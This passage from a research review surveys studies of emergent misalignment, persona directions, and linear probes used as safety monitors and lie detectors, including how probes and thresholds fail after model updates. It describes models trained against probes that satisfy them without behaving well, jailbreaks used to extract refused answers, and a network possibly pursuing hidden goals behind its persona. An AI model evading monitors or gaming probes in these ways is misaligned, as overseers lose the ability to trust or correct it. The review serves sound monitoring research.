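|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it from hidden states throughout training | 27.7 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Remove it from hidden states after training | 27.9 | 17.7 | 28.2 |
| Remove it from weight updates during training | 26.7 | 26.6 | – |
| Add its main direction to the original model | 0.0 | 45.4 | 0.0 |

In the first experiment, Nadaf lifted the restriction before testing, so the zero reflects what the model had learned. The result was the same when Nadaf first removed the subspace's component along the Assistant Axis. The subspace had an average cosine of 0.565 with that axis.

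Researchers usually find a misalignment direction by subtracting the original model's hidden states from the misaligned model's. The difference contains whatever the training changed, including anything it created, so even if removing it restores good behaviour, that doesn't show that the direction existed before the training. Nadaf fixed the subspace in advance, so it did exist before the training, and the outcome couldn't influence which subspace was chosen.

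The last row of the table is less informative than the first. The subspace came from telling the model that a harmful person was writing, so adding it should have much the same effect as prompting the model to be harmful. That effect doesn't show that bad training works through the same subspace.

The zero in the first row is hard to interpret because the restricted model also failed to learn the bad financial advice it was trained on. Its rate of bad advice within that subject fell from 90 per cent to zero, so it had nothing to generalise from. Nadaf accepts that the restriction may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. The random control is also weak, since four random directions carry very little of a typical hidden state and a model can easily do without them.

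### What the small ablation effects mean

Removing the subspace after training eliminated only about a third of the misaligned answers. If misalignment consisted of switching to a persona that the subspace represents, removing it should have stopped the misalignment. Nadaf suggests that the trained model may also express its misalignment by other routes, or that removing the subspace at three layers may be too weak an intervention.

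An earlier experiment, which Nadaf attributes to Soligo and colleagues, used the same Qwen model and makes the first explanation more likely. They computed a direction from the difference between the misaligned and original models. Removing it from the hidden states at every layer cut misalignment from 17 to 0.25 per cent, and removing it at a single layer cut misalignment to 4 per cent. This direction, found after the bad training, was far more effective at one layer than the persona subspace, fixed before the training, was at three. The training data and test questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that part of what bad training changes lies outside the persona subspace.

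The same experiment produced an even smaller effect when Soligo and colleagues removed their direction from the LoRA weight update instead of the hidden states. Misalignment fell only from 17 to 13 per cent. This means that the weight change mostly pointed in other directions (its cosine with the persona direction was 0.04) and that later layers turned its effects into movement along the persona direction. The result is therefore not evidence against a persona direction in the hidden states, where removal worked well. Nadaf's failed attempt to block the subspace in the weight updates fits this explanation.

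*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) also found partial effects, in Qwen2.5-32B. Removing a misalignment direction reduced the misalignment caused by bad medical advice from 21 to 10 per cent. Steering the model away from the direction during training instead raised misalignment from about 19 to 28 per cent, and from about 24 to 50 per cent in a 7-billion-parameter model. Random directions caused no such rise.

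### Selection among learned characters

The claim that training selects a character is stronger than the claim that it reuses old features, because a model could combine old traits into a character that no text contained. The best evidence for selection is that traits change together when the training data concern only one of them. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, and the Assistant took on those characters' traits. The stories contained no direct evidence about the Assistant, so the models probably represent the Assistant and human characters in overlapping ways.

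The idea that alignment training selects a character the base model already has explains the Assistant's general manner better than it explains refusal. Base models contain a counterpart to the Assistant's helpfulness, which can be used to steer them. But the base model's refusal direction had little effect in most of the aligned models Du and colleagues tested, so refusal seems to require more than selecting a character.

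The amount of misalignment depends partly on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt trained the same model on the same insecure code in two ways. LoRA produced 3.4 per cent misaligned answers, while updating all the weights produced 0.3 per cent. The author explanation doesn't predict this difference, because the code implies the same things about its author in both cases. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that adopting a bad persona is a shortcut, which is necessary when the weight update is small, while a larger update allows the model to learn the narrow task directly.

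Presenting the code as teaching material doesn't always reduce misalignment. In Nadaf's own training runs, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and models trained on the same code with an educational purpose did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time. Emergent misalignment is also less common than the early results suggested. Nadaf cites a replication attempt that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models.

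It is also unclear how much of this comes from pretraining. Nadaf's subspace came from an instruction-tuned model, so alignment training could have created or sharpened it. Drake and Eberstadt provide more direct evidence. They moved a misalignment direction from one model into another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions, which is a real but small effect.

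Vetter and colleagues tried to find the kind of text the features might have come from. Since the models' training data are not public, they searched a million pages from an open web collection for those that most activated 23 features that cause misalignment. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and control, and sarcastic opinion pieces. This fits the idea that the models learned bad characters from text about them, but the search shows only what activates the features now, which doesn't establish where they came from.

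Fine-tuning on the pages did not make the models coherently misaligned, even after the researchers cleaned up the text and added matching user questions. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6 per cent, in a model that was incoherent 32 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same pages produced a rate of 10.4 per cent, with fewer than a tenth of answers incoherent. Pairs based on random pages produced 4.0 per cent in the same model and settings, so the villainous content mattered, but so did the format or the machine-written style.

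Vetter and colleagues suggest that training has to attach a known persona to the assistant's role, and that a villain in a web page is not speaking in that role. But in *Story Imprinting*, the Assistant picked up traits from third-person stories that were not written in the assistant's format. The difference may be due to the character's resemblance to the Assistant. An experiment could test this by varying the resemblance while keeping the format fixed.

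Even a complete account of personas might not explain everything a model does. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether all of an AI assistant's goals belong to the character it plays, or whether the underlying network could have its own goals and play the Assistant to pursue them. The experiments on persona directions can't answer this, because they measure which character the model is playing and would miss a goal that stayed the same across characters.

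## Whether a probe still works after the model is retrained

Developers often retrain and replace their models. If each new version needed a new probe, someone would have to collect labelled examples again and record the new model's hidden states on them. Truth probes may not need replacing, since those Du and colleagues trained on a Llama base model worked about as well on the Instruct model. Probes for harmful requests are a harder case, because alignment training deliberately changes how a model treats such requests.

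### Eight successors of four base models

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's own chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, which here meant fine-tuning on about 800,000 text samples produced with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

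The training prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe counterparts that use the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, and "How can I kill a person?" is not. Tsatsos averaged the hidden states of each prompt's last eight tokens, fitted a logistic regression to them, and tested it on types of prompt left out of training. The table shows how the AUROC changed when the probe was applied to each successor, and the rotation, which is the angle between the base model's safety direction and the successor's. The safety direction is the difference between the mean hidden states of unsafe and safe prompts.

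| Base model | AUROC on base | Change on distilled model | Rotation | Change on chat model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The safety direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC barely changed, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC. On prompts from a second benchmark, OR-Bench, the AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. With only 450 XSTest prompts, small losses are hard to rule out. The interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math model includes losses of up to 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that these intervals are too narrow.

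Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation rotated them about as much as the safety direction, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

Reinforcement learning changed the hidden states far less than distillation did. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested versions of the base models trained by reinforcement learning alone. On the same prompts, these models' hidden states had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The probes worked just as well on the reinforcement-learning versions, but the hidden states had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a larger change.

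In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the probe direction also moved mostly during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The probe is meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the directions after SFT, after DPO and in the final reasoning model had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another. Their similarity with the base model's direction was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one.

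### What a rotation should cost

A simple model shows why a rotation of 30 degrees can do so little damage. Suppose that a probe's scores for safe and unsafe prompts follow two normal distributions with the same spread, and that their means are d standard deviations apart. The difference between a random unsafe score and a random safe one is also normal, with a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, and the AUROC is the chance that it is positive:

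AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Now suppose that each class forms a round cloud, equally spread in every direction, and that retraining rotates the line between the two centres by an angle θ. The old probe measures only the part of the separation that lies along its own direction:

new d = d × cos θ

A rotation of 30 degrees multiplies the separation by the cosine of the angle, 0.866. A separation of 4 standard deviations shrinks to 3.46, and the AUROC falls from 0.998 to 0.993. A separation of 1.5 shrinks to 1.30, and the AUROC falls from 0.856 to 0.821, a drop seven times as large. A probe that starts with a separation of 4 would still have an AUROC of 0.921 after a rotation of 60 degrees.

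On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation that a new probe trained on the successor achieved, while this formula predicts 82 to 86 per cent from the angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights and so did not affect its scores. In the earlier example with two-number states, suppose retraining moves the true statements to (2,3) and (3,3) and leaves the false ones at (0,1) and (1,1). The truth direction rotates 45 degrees, from (2,0) to (2,2), but the old probe uses only the first number, so it gives every statement the same score as before. This explanation is tentative because it rests on four model families, and probes on the chat models did not consistently do better than the formula predicts.

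The classes also became slightly easier to separate. In all eight successors, a newly trained probe had an AUROC 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the base model's probe had on the base model. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similar result for truth in OLMo-3, where post-training lowered the probe's error however many labelled examples it learned from. Because the classes are easier to separate after retraining, comparing the old probe's AUROC on a successor with its AUROC on the base model hides some of the loss from rotation. The old probe's AUROC was 0.006 to 0.033 lower than that of a new probe trained on the same successor, which is still a small loss in exchange for not having to train another.

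### Harmful requests and alarming words

A probe could also keep working after retraining simply because it responds mainly to alarming words, which stay the same whichever model processes the prompt. Tsatsos therefore trained text-only classifiers on the same prompts. The best of them counted short sequences of characters.

On XSTest, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.728, well below the probes' 0.878 to 0.931, so words alone can't explain the probes' success there. On OR-Bench, the classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840, but the margin for Llama was only 0.03.

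OR-Bench includes 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that its moderation process judged safe. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of these on the base models. They flagged 59 to 81 per cent of the toxic prompts and at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions. The probes evidently respond to how a request sounds as well as to whether it is harmful. A monitor built this way would interrupt many people asking legitimate questions about sensitive subjects.

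False alarms became more common after the transfer. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68 per cent of the harmless but alarming prompts, although their AUROC had hardly changed.

### Stable rankings and unstable thresholds

Shifting all the scores by the same moderate amount makes a fixed threshold unreliable but leaves AUROC unchanged. If the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed and a threshold flags 1 per cent of them, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations makes it flag 15 per cent.

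Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless ones, and kept both fixed through 16 public model updates. In the update from the Mistral-7B v0.1 base model to its Instruct version, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, although the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. The share of harmful prompts caught also rose, from 39.6 to 79.1 per cent, so a developer who tracked only detections would have thought the monitor had improved.

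The next update, from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2, had the opposite effect. The monitor flagged far fewer harmless prompts, but the share of harmful prompts it caught also fell, from 73.8 to 36.5 per cent. The AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, so it again barely reflected the change.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons that mostly went from a base model to its Instruct version. In nine other comparisons, mostly involving updates to models that already had some post-training, it at least doubled in two and at least halved in one. Shire and Kim caution that the two groups also differed in data and prompt format, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

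A uniform shift in scores seldom fully explained the change in the false-positive rate. The first group included 120 examined combinations of model, data set and layer in which that rate had changed by a factor of more than 1.5. Allowing for changes in both the average and the spread of the harmless scores reproduced the new rate to within that factor in 103 of them, compared with 32 when allowing for the average alone.

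A developer can easily recalibrate the probe by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold so that the probe flags 1 per cent of them. In the first group, this brought the average false-positive rate back to within 2 per cent of its target in every comparison. On the Mistral Instruct model, the recalibrated probe caught 35.1 per cent of harmful prompts, slightly fewer than before the update, so its apparent improvement had come from flagging more prompts, harmful and harmless alike.

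The stored prompts must resemble those the monitor will see in use. A threshold that Tsatsos chose to catch 90 per cent of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19 to 34 per cent of OR-Bench's toxic prompts on the same model.

### Fine-tuning that makes probes fail

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning can also damage the ranking itself. Duan trained four kinds of probe on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and kept the probes fixed while changing the models in twelve ways. Some changes were quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. The others were LoRA fine-tuning for general instructions, safety or the removal of personal information. Duan ran 2,520 tests, covering six layers and five versions of each probe.

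In Duan's tests, quantisation lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1 to 3 per cent of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43 per cent, and in 54 per cent when the model was already quantised. After fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUROC below 0.70. Merging the LoRA update into the model's weights made almost no difference, so the damage came from the update itself rather than from how it was applied.

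The results also depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect:

| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before | Median change | Share with a big drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% |

These shares combine fine-tuned and quantised models, which makes the probes look more robust to fine-tuning than they were. A third of the tests involved quantisation, but only 16 of the 768 big drops came from it. For fine-tuned models alone, the share must therefore be above 80 per cent for the personal-information probes and between 8 and 12 per cent for the XSTest probes.

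The weaker a probe was at the start, the more often its AUROC dropped by a large amount. This is partly because of how AUROC is calculated. A probe that starts at 0.848 drops by 0.05 when it loses about 19 per cent of its separation, while one that starts at 0.993 has to lose about 35 per cent. A fixed cut-off is therefore a stricter test for weak probes. That doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the median changes correspond to losing roughly a third of the separation for personal information and 8 per cent for XSTest. Duan adds that some of the fine-tuning directly retrained how the models handle personal information.

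In most cases the information was still in the hidden states. Probes retrained on the fine-tuned models recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUROC. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix that maps the new hidden states back to the old ones. The old probe then takes the mapped states as input. Of 216 tests, 111 needed repair, and this method worked in all 111.

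Duan used a lenient standard, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. The personal-information probes exceeded this standard. Their AUROC was originally about 0.855, and the repair brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861. The repair failed when Duan shuffled the pairs of old and new states before fitting the matrix, so it depends on pairing each old state with its corresponding new one.

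*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) independently reports that a similar map restored probes in all nine cases of continued training. Rotation alone corrected about half of the drift, so retraining does more than rotate the hidden states. Mapping the states back doesn't reliably fix the threshold, so a developer would still have to reset it. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map, and with one of them the false-positive rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every comparison.

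### Why the results differ

In both studies, probes kept nearly all of their AUROC on XSTest. The disagreement is about other properties, none of which Tsatsos tested except the related OR-Bench prompts. Neither study tested probes for deception.

Tsatsos and Duan also started from different models. Tsatsos took probes trained on a base model and applied them to the models that developers later released. Duan started from instruction-tuned models and examined what happens when someone customises them. But there is no obvious reason why probes trained on an instruction-tuned model should be more fragile than probes trained on a base model. DeepSeek's distillation was a much heavier intervention than a LoRA update, and in Shire and Kim's experiments thresholds failed less often when the model had already had some post-training.

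The position where the probe reads the hidden states is a more likely cause. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of a plain prompt, which are part of the request. Duan used only the final token of a chat-format prompt, where the model is about to answer. Laubrock's probes for human and AI text also lost more separation where the answer forms. In the units of the formula above, the average loss was at most 0.15 at the positions of the text, but 0.7 to 1.9 at the last position in the upper third of the layers. Reducing a probe's separation from 2 to 1 would lower its AUROC from 0.921 to 0.760.

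One of Shire and Kim's checks fits this explanation. Their probe's AUROC rose by 0.003 from OLMo 2's base model to its SFT model when they averaged over the prompt, but fell by 0.048 when they used the last position. They chose the layer again for the last-position test, so position may not be the only cause of the difference.

Token position can't explain everything, because Duan's XSTest probes also used the last token and were stable. The property being probed also matters. A probe for broadly harmful requests that averages over the prompt will probably keep its ranking of prompts, though its threshold needs checking. A probe for something narrower, such as personal information, needs a full test after any fine-tuning.

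### Information that the aligned model refuses to give

If a probe trained on a base model still works on the aligned model, it may reveal information that the aligned model withholds. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) tested this with questions that aligned models usually refuse, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. The tests covered two Gemma 2 models and Yi-6B, each in a base and an aligned version.

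The base models answered the questions directly. Shrivastava and Holtzman recorded each base model's hidden state at the end of a neutral sentence, "This document describes" followed by the name of the country or occupation. They trained a linear probe to predict the model's numerical answer from that state. They then applied the probe to the aligned model's state for the same sentence. Finally, they compared the probe's predictions with the numbers the aligned model gave when a jailbreak prompt overcame its refusal.

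For many attributes of countries and occupations, a probe trained on the base model predicted these numbers about as well as one trained on the aligned model. For the average IQ of countries, probes trained on the aligned models reached correlations above 0.8. The base probes often did much worse for political figures and invented names, but in many of those cases the probe trained on the aligned model also did poorly.

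Calling what the probes recovered "knowledge" overstates the result. Many of these quantities are ill-defined or impossible to measure reliably, and Shrivastava and Holtzman compared the probes' predictions with the model's own answers, not with facts. They also reported the best layer for each attribute, which biases the reported correlations upward. Correlation, like AUROC, doesn't change when every prediction is off by the same amount, so a probe could rank countries correctly and still get every number wrong.

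The probe may also have learned something more general, such as a country's wealth. If wealth is related to the answers to several of these questions, a probe that detected it would appear to have found a belief about each one that the model refuses to state. Still, the results show that alignment training changed whether the model would answer but left in place much of what the probes used.

Shrivastava and Holtzman also argue that the aligned models use the information the probe detects. They asked the models, again with a jailbreak prompt, which of two occupations ranked higher on an attribute, and converted the answers into a ranking. For IQ and the percentage of women, one Gemma model's rankings correlated above 0.7 with the probe's predictions. The two ways of extracting the information therefore agree, but showing that the model uses it would require an intervention on the hidden states.

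### Training a model against a probe

None of these studies used the probe in the retraining. Developers could instead use a probe as a training signal, penalising hidden states that it classifies as harmful or dishonest. However, a model trained against a fixed probe can learn to make that probe unreliable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments in which the researchers kept updating the probes as the model changed.

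The researchers used two models that readily complied with harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct without its refusal behaviour, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. They trained both against probes for harmfulness, and trained a third model, Qwen3-14B, against probes for dishonesty. The training included a KL penalty to limit other changes in the models' output.

With updated probes, compliance with harmful requests fell substantially. Qwen's score on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. Its average score on three tests of general ability stayed about the same. The researchers chose which version of the model to report partly by its score on the same 100 MASK prompts, so the true gain may be somewhat smaller.

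The training improved the models' behaviour, but new linear probes trained on the finished models could still detect both harmfulness and dishonesty. The probes separated harmful from harmless answers with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the two original models. For dishonesty, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99.

This is good news for monitoring, but the main test was fairly easy. The new probes learned from labelled examples and were scored on others from the same source. They show that the model still represents the difference between honest and dishonest text of that kind. A monitor would have to recognise dishonesty in the model's own answers, including kinds missing from its training examples.

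The harmfulness training also shows that a model can satisfy a probe without behaving well. The trained models almost never refused outright. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model treated "bomb" as the name of a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers, especially Mistral's, were incoherent. The probe penalised harmful content, but the training gave the models no signal of what a good refusal looks like. The honesty training did not have this problem, and Qwen's answers remained coherent and often challenged the false premise in the question.

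## Reading truth and falsehood from statements

A probe that keeps working after retraining is useful as a lie detector only if it detects what the model believes. Today's truth probes mostly follow methods from 2022 and 2023. These methods often separate true from false statements well, but researchers still disagree about whether they detect a model's beliefs.

### Learning from labelled sentences

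Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reasoned in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* that a model needs to track whether a text is true to predict how it continues. For example, the sentence after "The sun orbits the Earth" may well call this an old misconception, while the sentence after "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be about other planets.

A model can still write something false, partly because it generates one token at a time and each token limits how the sentence can end. Few true endings remain after "Pluto is the smallest", for example. When Azaria and Mitchell asked GPT-4 to complete that sentence, it added "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is the second largest.

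Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they took true sentences from tables of facts and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They then trained a small neural network to tell true sentences from false ones using the language model's hidden states. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning which facts about one topic were true.

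The classifier's average accuracy at the best of five layers was 71 per cent for OPT-6.7B and 83 per cent for Llama 2 7B. Prompting OPT to judge the statements, with a few labelled examples, gave only 54 per cent. The same kind of classifier also scored 54 per cent on hidden states from BERT, an older language model, so the wording of the statements probably did not reveal which were true.

The classifier did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written, which are closer to what a lie detector has to judge. Its accuracy was 56 to 64 per cent, depending on the layer, and it rated too many sentences as true. Resetting the threshold using some of these sentences raised the best accuracy on the rest to 71 per cent. Some of the labels were debatable. The human judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter.

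### Contrast-consistent search

A classifier of this kind needs labels, and people can only label statements whose truth they know. A few months earlier, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) had proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

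The method answers each question twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No", and records the model's hidden state for both versions. A linear probe turns the two states into probabilities, p⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and p⁻ that the "No" version is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise, on average over all questions,

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe trained on it alone could output 0.5 every time. The second term penalises this, because it is small only when the probe gives at least one of the two versions a low probability. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0 + 0.25, whereas 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04. Giving both versions a probability of 0 makes the second term 0 but the first term 1.

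The most obvious difference between the two versions is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and do the same for "No". But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent remaining feature may still not be knowledge. The loss also can't determine which answers the probe should call true, since a probe that gets every answer backwards can have an equally low loss. Burns and colleagues scored each probe's answers both as given and reversed, then reported the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50 per cent.

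"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models and ten data sets, including film reviews and news topics as well as factual questions. CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, excluding one model that had already trained on most of the data. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, averaged 67.2 per cent. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent, so the hidden states contained much more usable information than CCS found.

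One test used prompts that began with wrongly answered questions, to encourage the model to make more mistakes. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of the CCS probe rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. A probe can therefore stay accurate even when the model's answers get worse. But the misleading prompts had little effect on most of the models, so this evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

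### The objection from negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt both methods on LLaMA 30B. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier again did well on topics left out of its training data, with accuracies of 69 to 97 per cent. Its accuracy fell to between 37 and 56 per cent on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and five of the six results were worse than guessing.

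Adding the original versions of the test sentences to the training data, along with negated sentences about another topic, raised accuracy to only 53 to 63 per cent. CCS failed differently. *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a short version of the paper, reports that CCS probes reached a very low loss on simple statements and their negations but were only 50 to 57 per cent accurate. The probes had found something other than truth that differed consistently within each pair.

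The choice of layers may explain part of this. Levinstein and Herrmann used only the last layer and two others near the end, but Azaria and Mitchell had found that a classifier on Llama 2 7B scored 83 per cent at the middle layer and 71 per cent at the last.

Their conceptual objection applies to probes at any layer. Researchers can label only statements that are reasonably uncontroversial, and among those, the true statements are almost the same ones that are commonly believed or appear in many textbooks. A probe that detects common belief would score well on such data. If a few labels repeated popular mistakes, it would even score higher than a probe that detects truth.

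They also warn against treating a probe's output as the model's degree of confidence. If a CCS probe assigns 0.6 to a statement and 0.4 to its negation, changing those outputs to 0.99 and 0.01 cuts the loss from 0.16 to 0.0001, however unsure the model is. CCS can therefore at best indicate which statements a model accepts.

### Truth directions and their causal tests

Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied negation in *The Geometry of Truth*, using Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They suggested that a probe trained on statements without negation may partly learn a feature other than truth, such as whether two terms are closely associated, as Beijing and China are.

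Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, one for whether the statement is true and one for whether its terms are associated, as "Beijing" and "China" are, and that association has twice the effect. A plain true statement has the state (1,2) and a plain false one (0,0), so a difference-of-means probe trained on plain statements uses the direction (1,2). The true statement "Beijing is not in France" has the state (1,0) and scores 1, while the false statement "Beijing is not in China" has the state (0,2) and scores 4, so the probe ranks the false statement above the true one. If the training data contain equal numbers of plain and negated statements, the averages are (1,1) for true statements and (0,1) for false ones. Their difference is (1,0), so association no longer affects the score.

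Training probes on statements together with their opposites improved their accuracy on new kinds of statement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false for "x is larger than y" was opposite to the direction for "x is smaller than y", but in the 70-billion-parameter model the two kinds of statement shared one direction. Probes trained on these number comparisons classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with over 95 per cent accuracy in both models. Spanish vocabulary has little to do with arithmetic, so this is good evidence of a general truth feature.

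That feature differs from how probable the text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones in some sets where truth and probability conflict.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the directions affect the model's answers. They found by patching that the states at the end of a statement influence whether the model calls it true. They then added the truth direction to these states for false statements about Spanish words and subtracted it for true ones. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model became as confident in the wrong label as it normally is in the right one.

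| Direction learned from | Method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, plain and negated | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
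| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

Among the directions learned from true and false statements, the difference of means had the largest steering effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, although the methods classified statements about equally well. Marks and Tegmark explain that logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates the classes. If another feature overlaps with truth, the learned direction tilts to avoid interference from it, which improves classification but makes the direction less suitable for steering. Du and colleagues later used a difference of means to compare truth directions in base and aligned models.

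The fourth row of the table weakens the causal evidence. A direction learned from text that states no facts moved the smaller model's answers by 0.70 and 0.54, although it was poor at classifying statements. The effect may arise because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 among the Spanish statements. A large effect on answers about truth therefore doesn't prove that a direction represents truth.

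### What would count as a belief

Marks and Tegmark solved much of the negation problem in the larger models, but they acknowledge that their simple statements cannot separate truth from what people commonly believe. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for counting a representation as a belief: it should track the truth (accuracy), obey logic and probability (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity) and influence what the model does (use). Accuracy or coherence alone is too weak a test, because many structures in a large network could satisfy either.

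Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied these criteria and got more favourable results. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probe's direction reliably changed their behaviour. Training on varied data gave directions that worked across subjects. Coherence, the criterion at issue in the negation tests, was only moderate. They conclude that models can have beliefs on some philosophical accounts, such as those that define a belief by the role it plays.

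### Harmful and safe statements

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) adapted CCS to study harm. They assembled matched pairs of harmful and safe sentences and tested 16 language models. Their two metrics, Polar-Consistency and the Contradiction Index, are meant to measure whether a model's internal representation stays consistent when a statement is turned into its opposite.

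The results varied between architectures and between layers. As a check, the researchers replaced the negating word with a meaningless marker. Scores fell in models whose representations were otherwise well aligned, but not in the others. The drop suggests that the scores depend on what the negation means and not just on the presence of an extra token. The lack of a drop in the other models is harder to interpret, because a score that is already low has less room to fall.

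The metrics also can't show that a model behaves in an aligned way. In Du and colleagues' study, the Llama base model distinguished harmful from harmless requests but seldom refused the harmful ones.

### Truth probes follow the persona

Once-common beliefs that are now known to be false are a harder test of what a truth probe detects. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then called 41 to 89 per cent of that era's false beliefs true, compared with 3 to 6 per cent without the persona, and the truth-probe scores also shifted towards "true".

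Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0 to 13 per cent. If the models used these directions to produce the scholar's answers, removing them should have brought back the modern answers. Ghosh also tried a probe at the position where the answer forms. Its scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1 to 18 per cent of the effect.

The probe scores the same sentence differently depending on the character the model is playing, so the score doesn't measure one fixed belief. The probe may be detecting what the current character believes, or what the text will go on to treat as true. In either case, a monitor that uses the probe could miss a falsehood that the model states in character.

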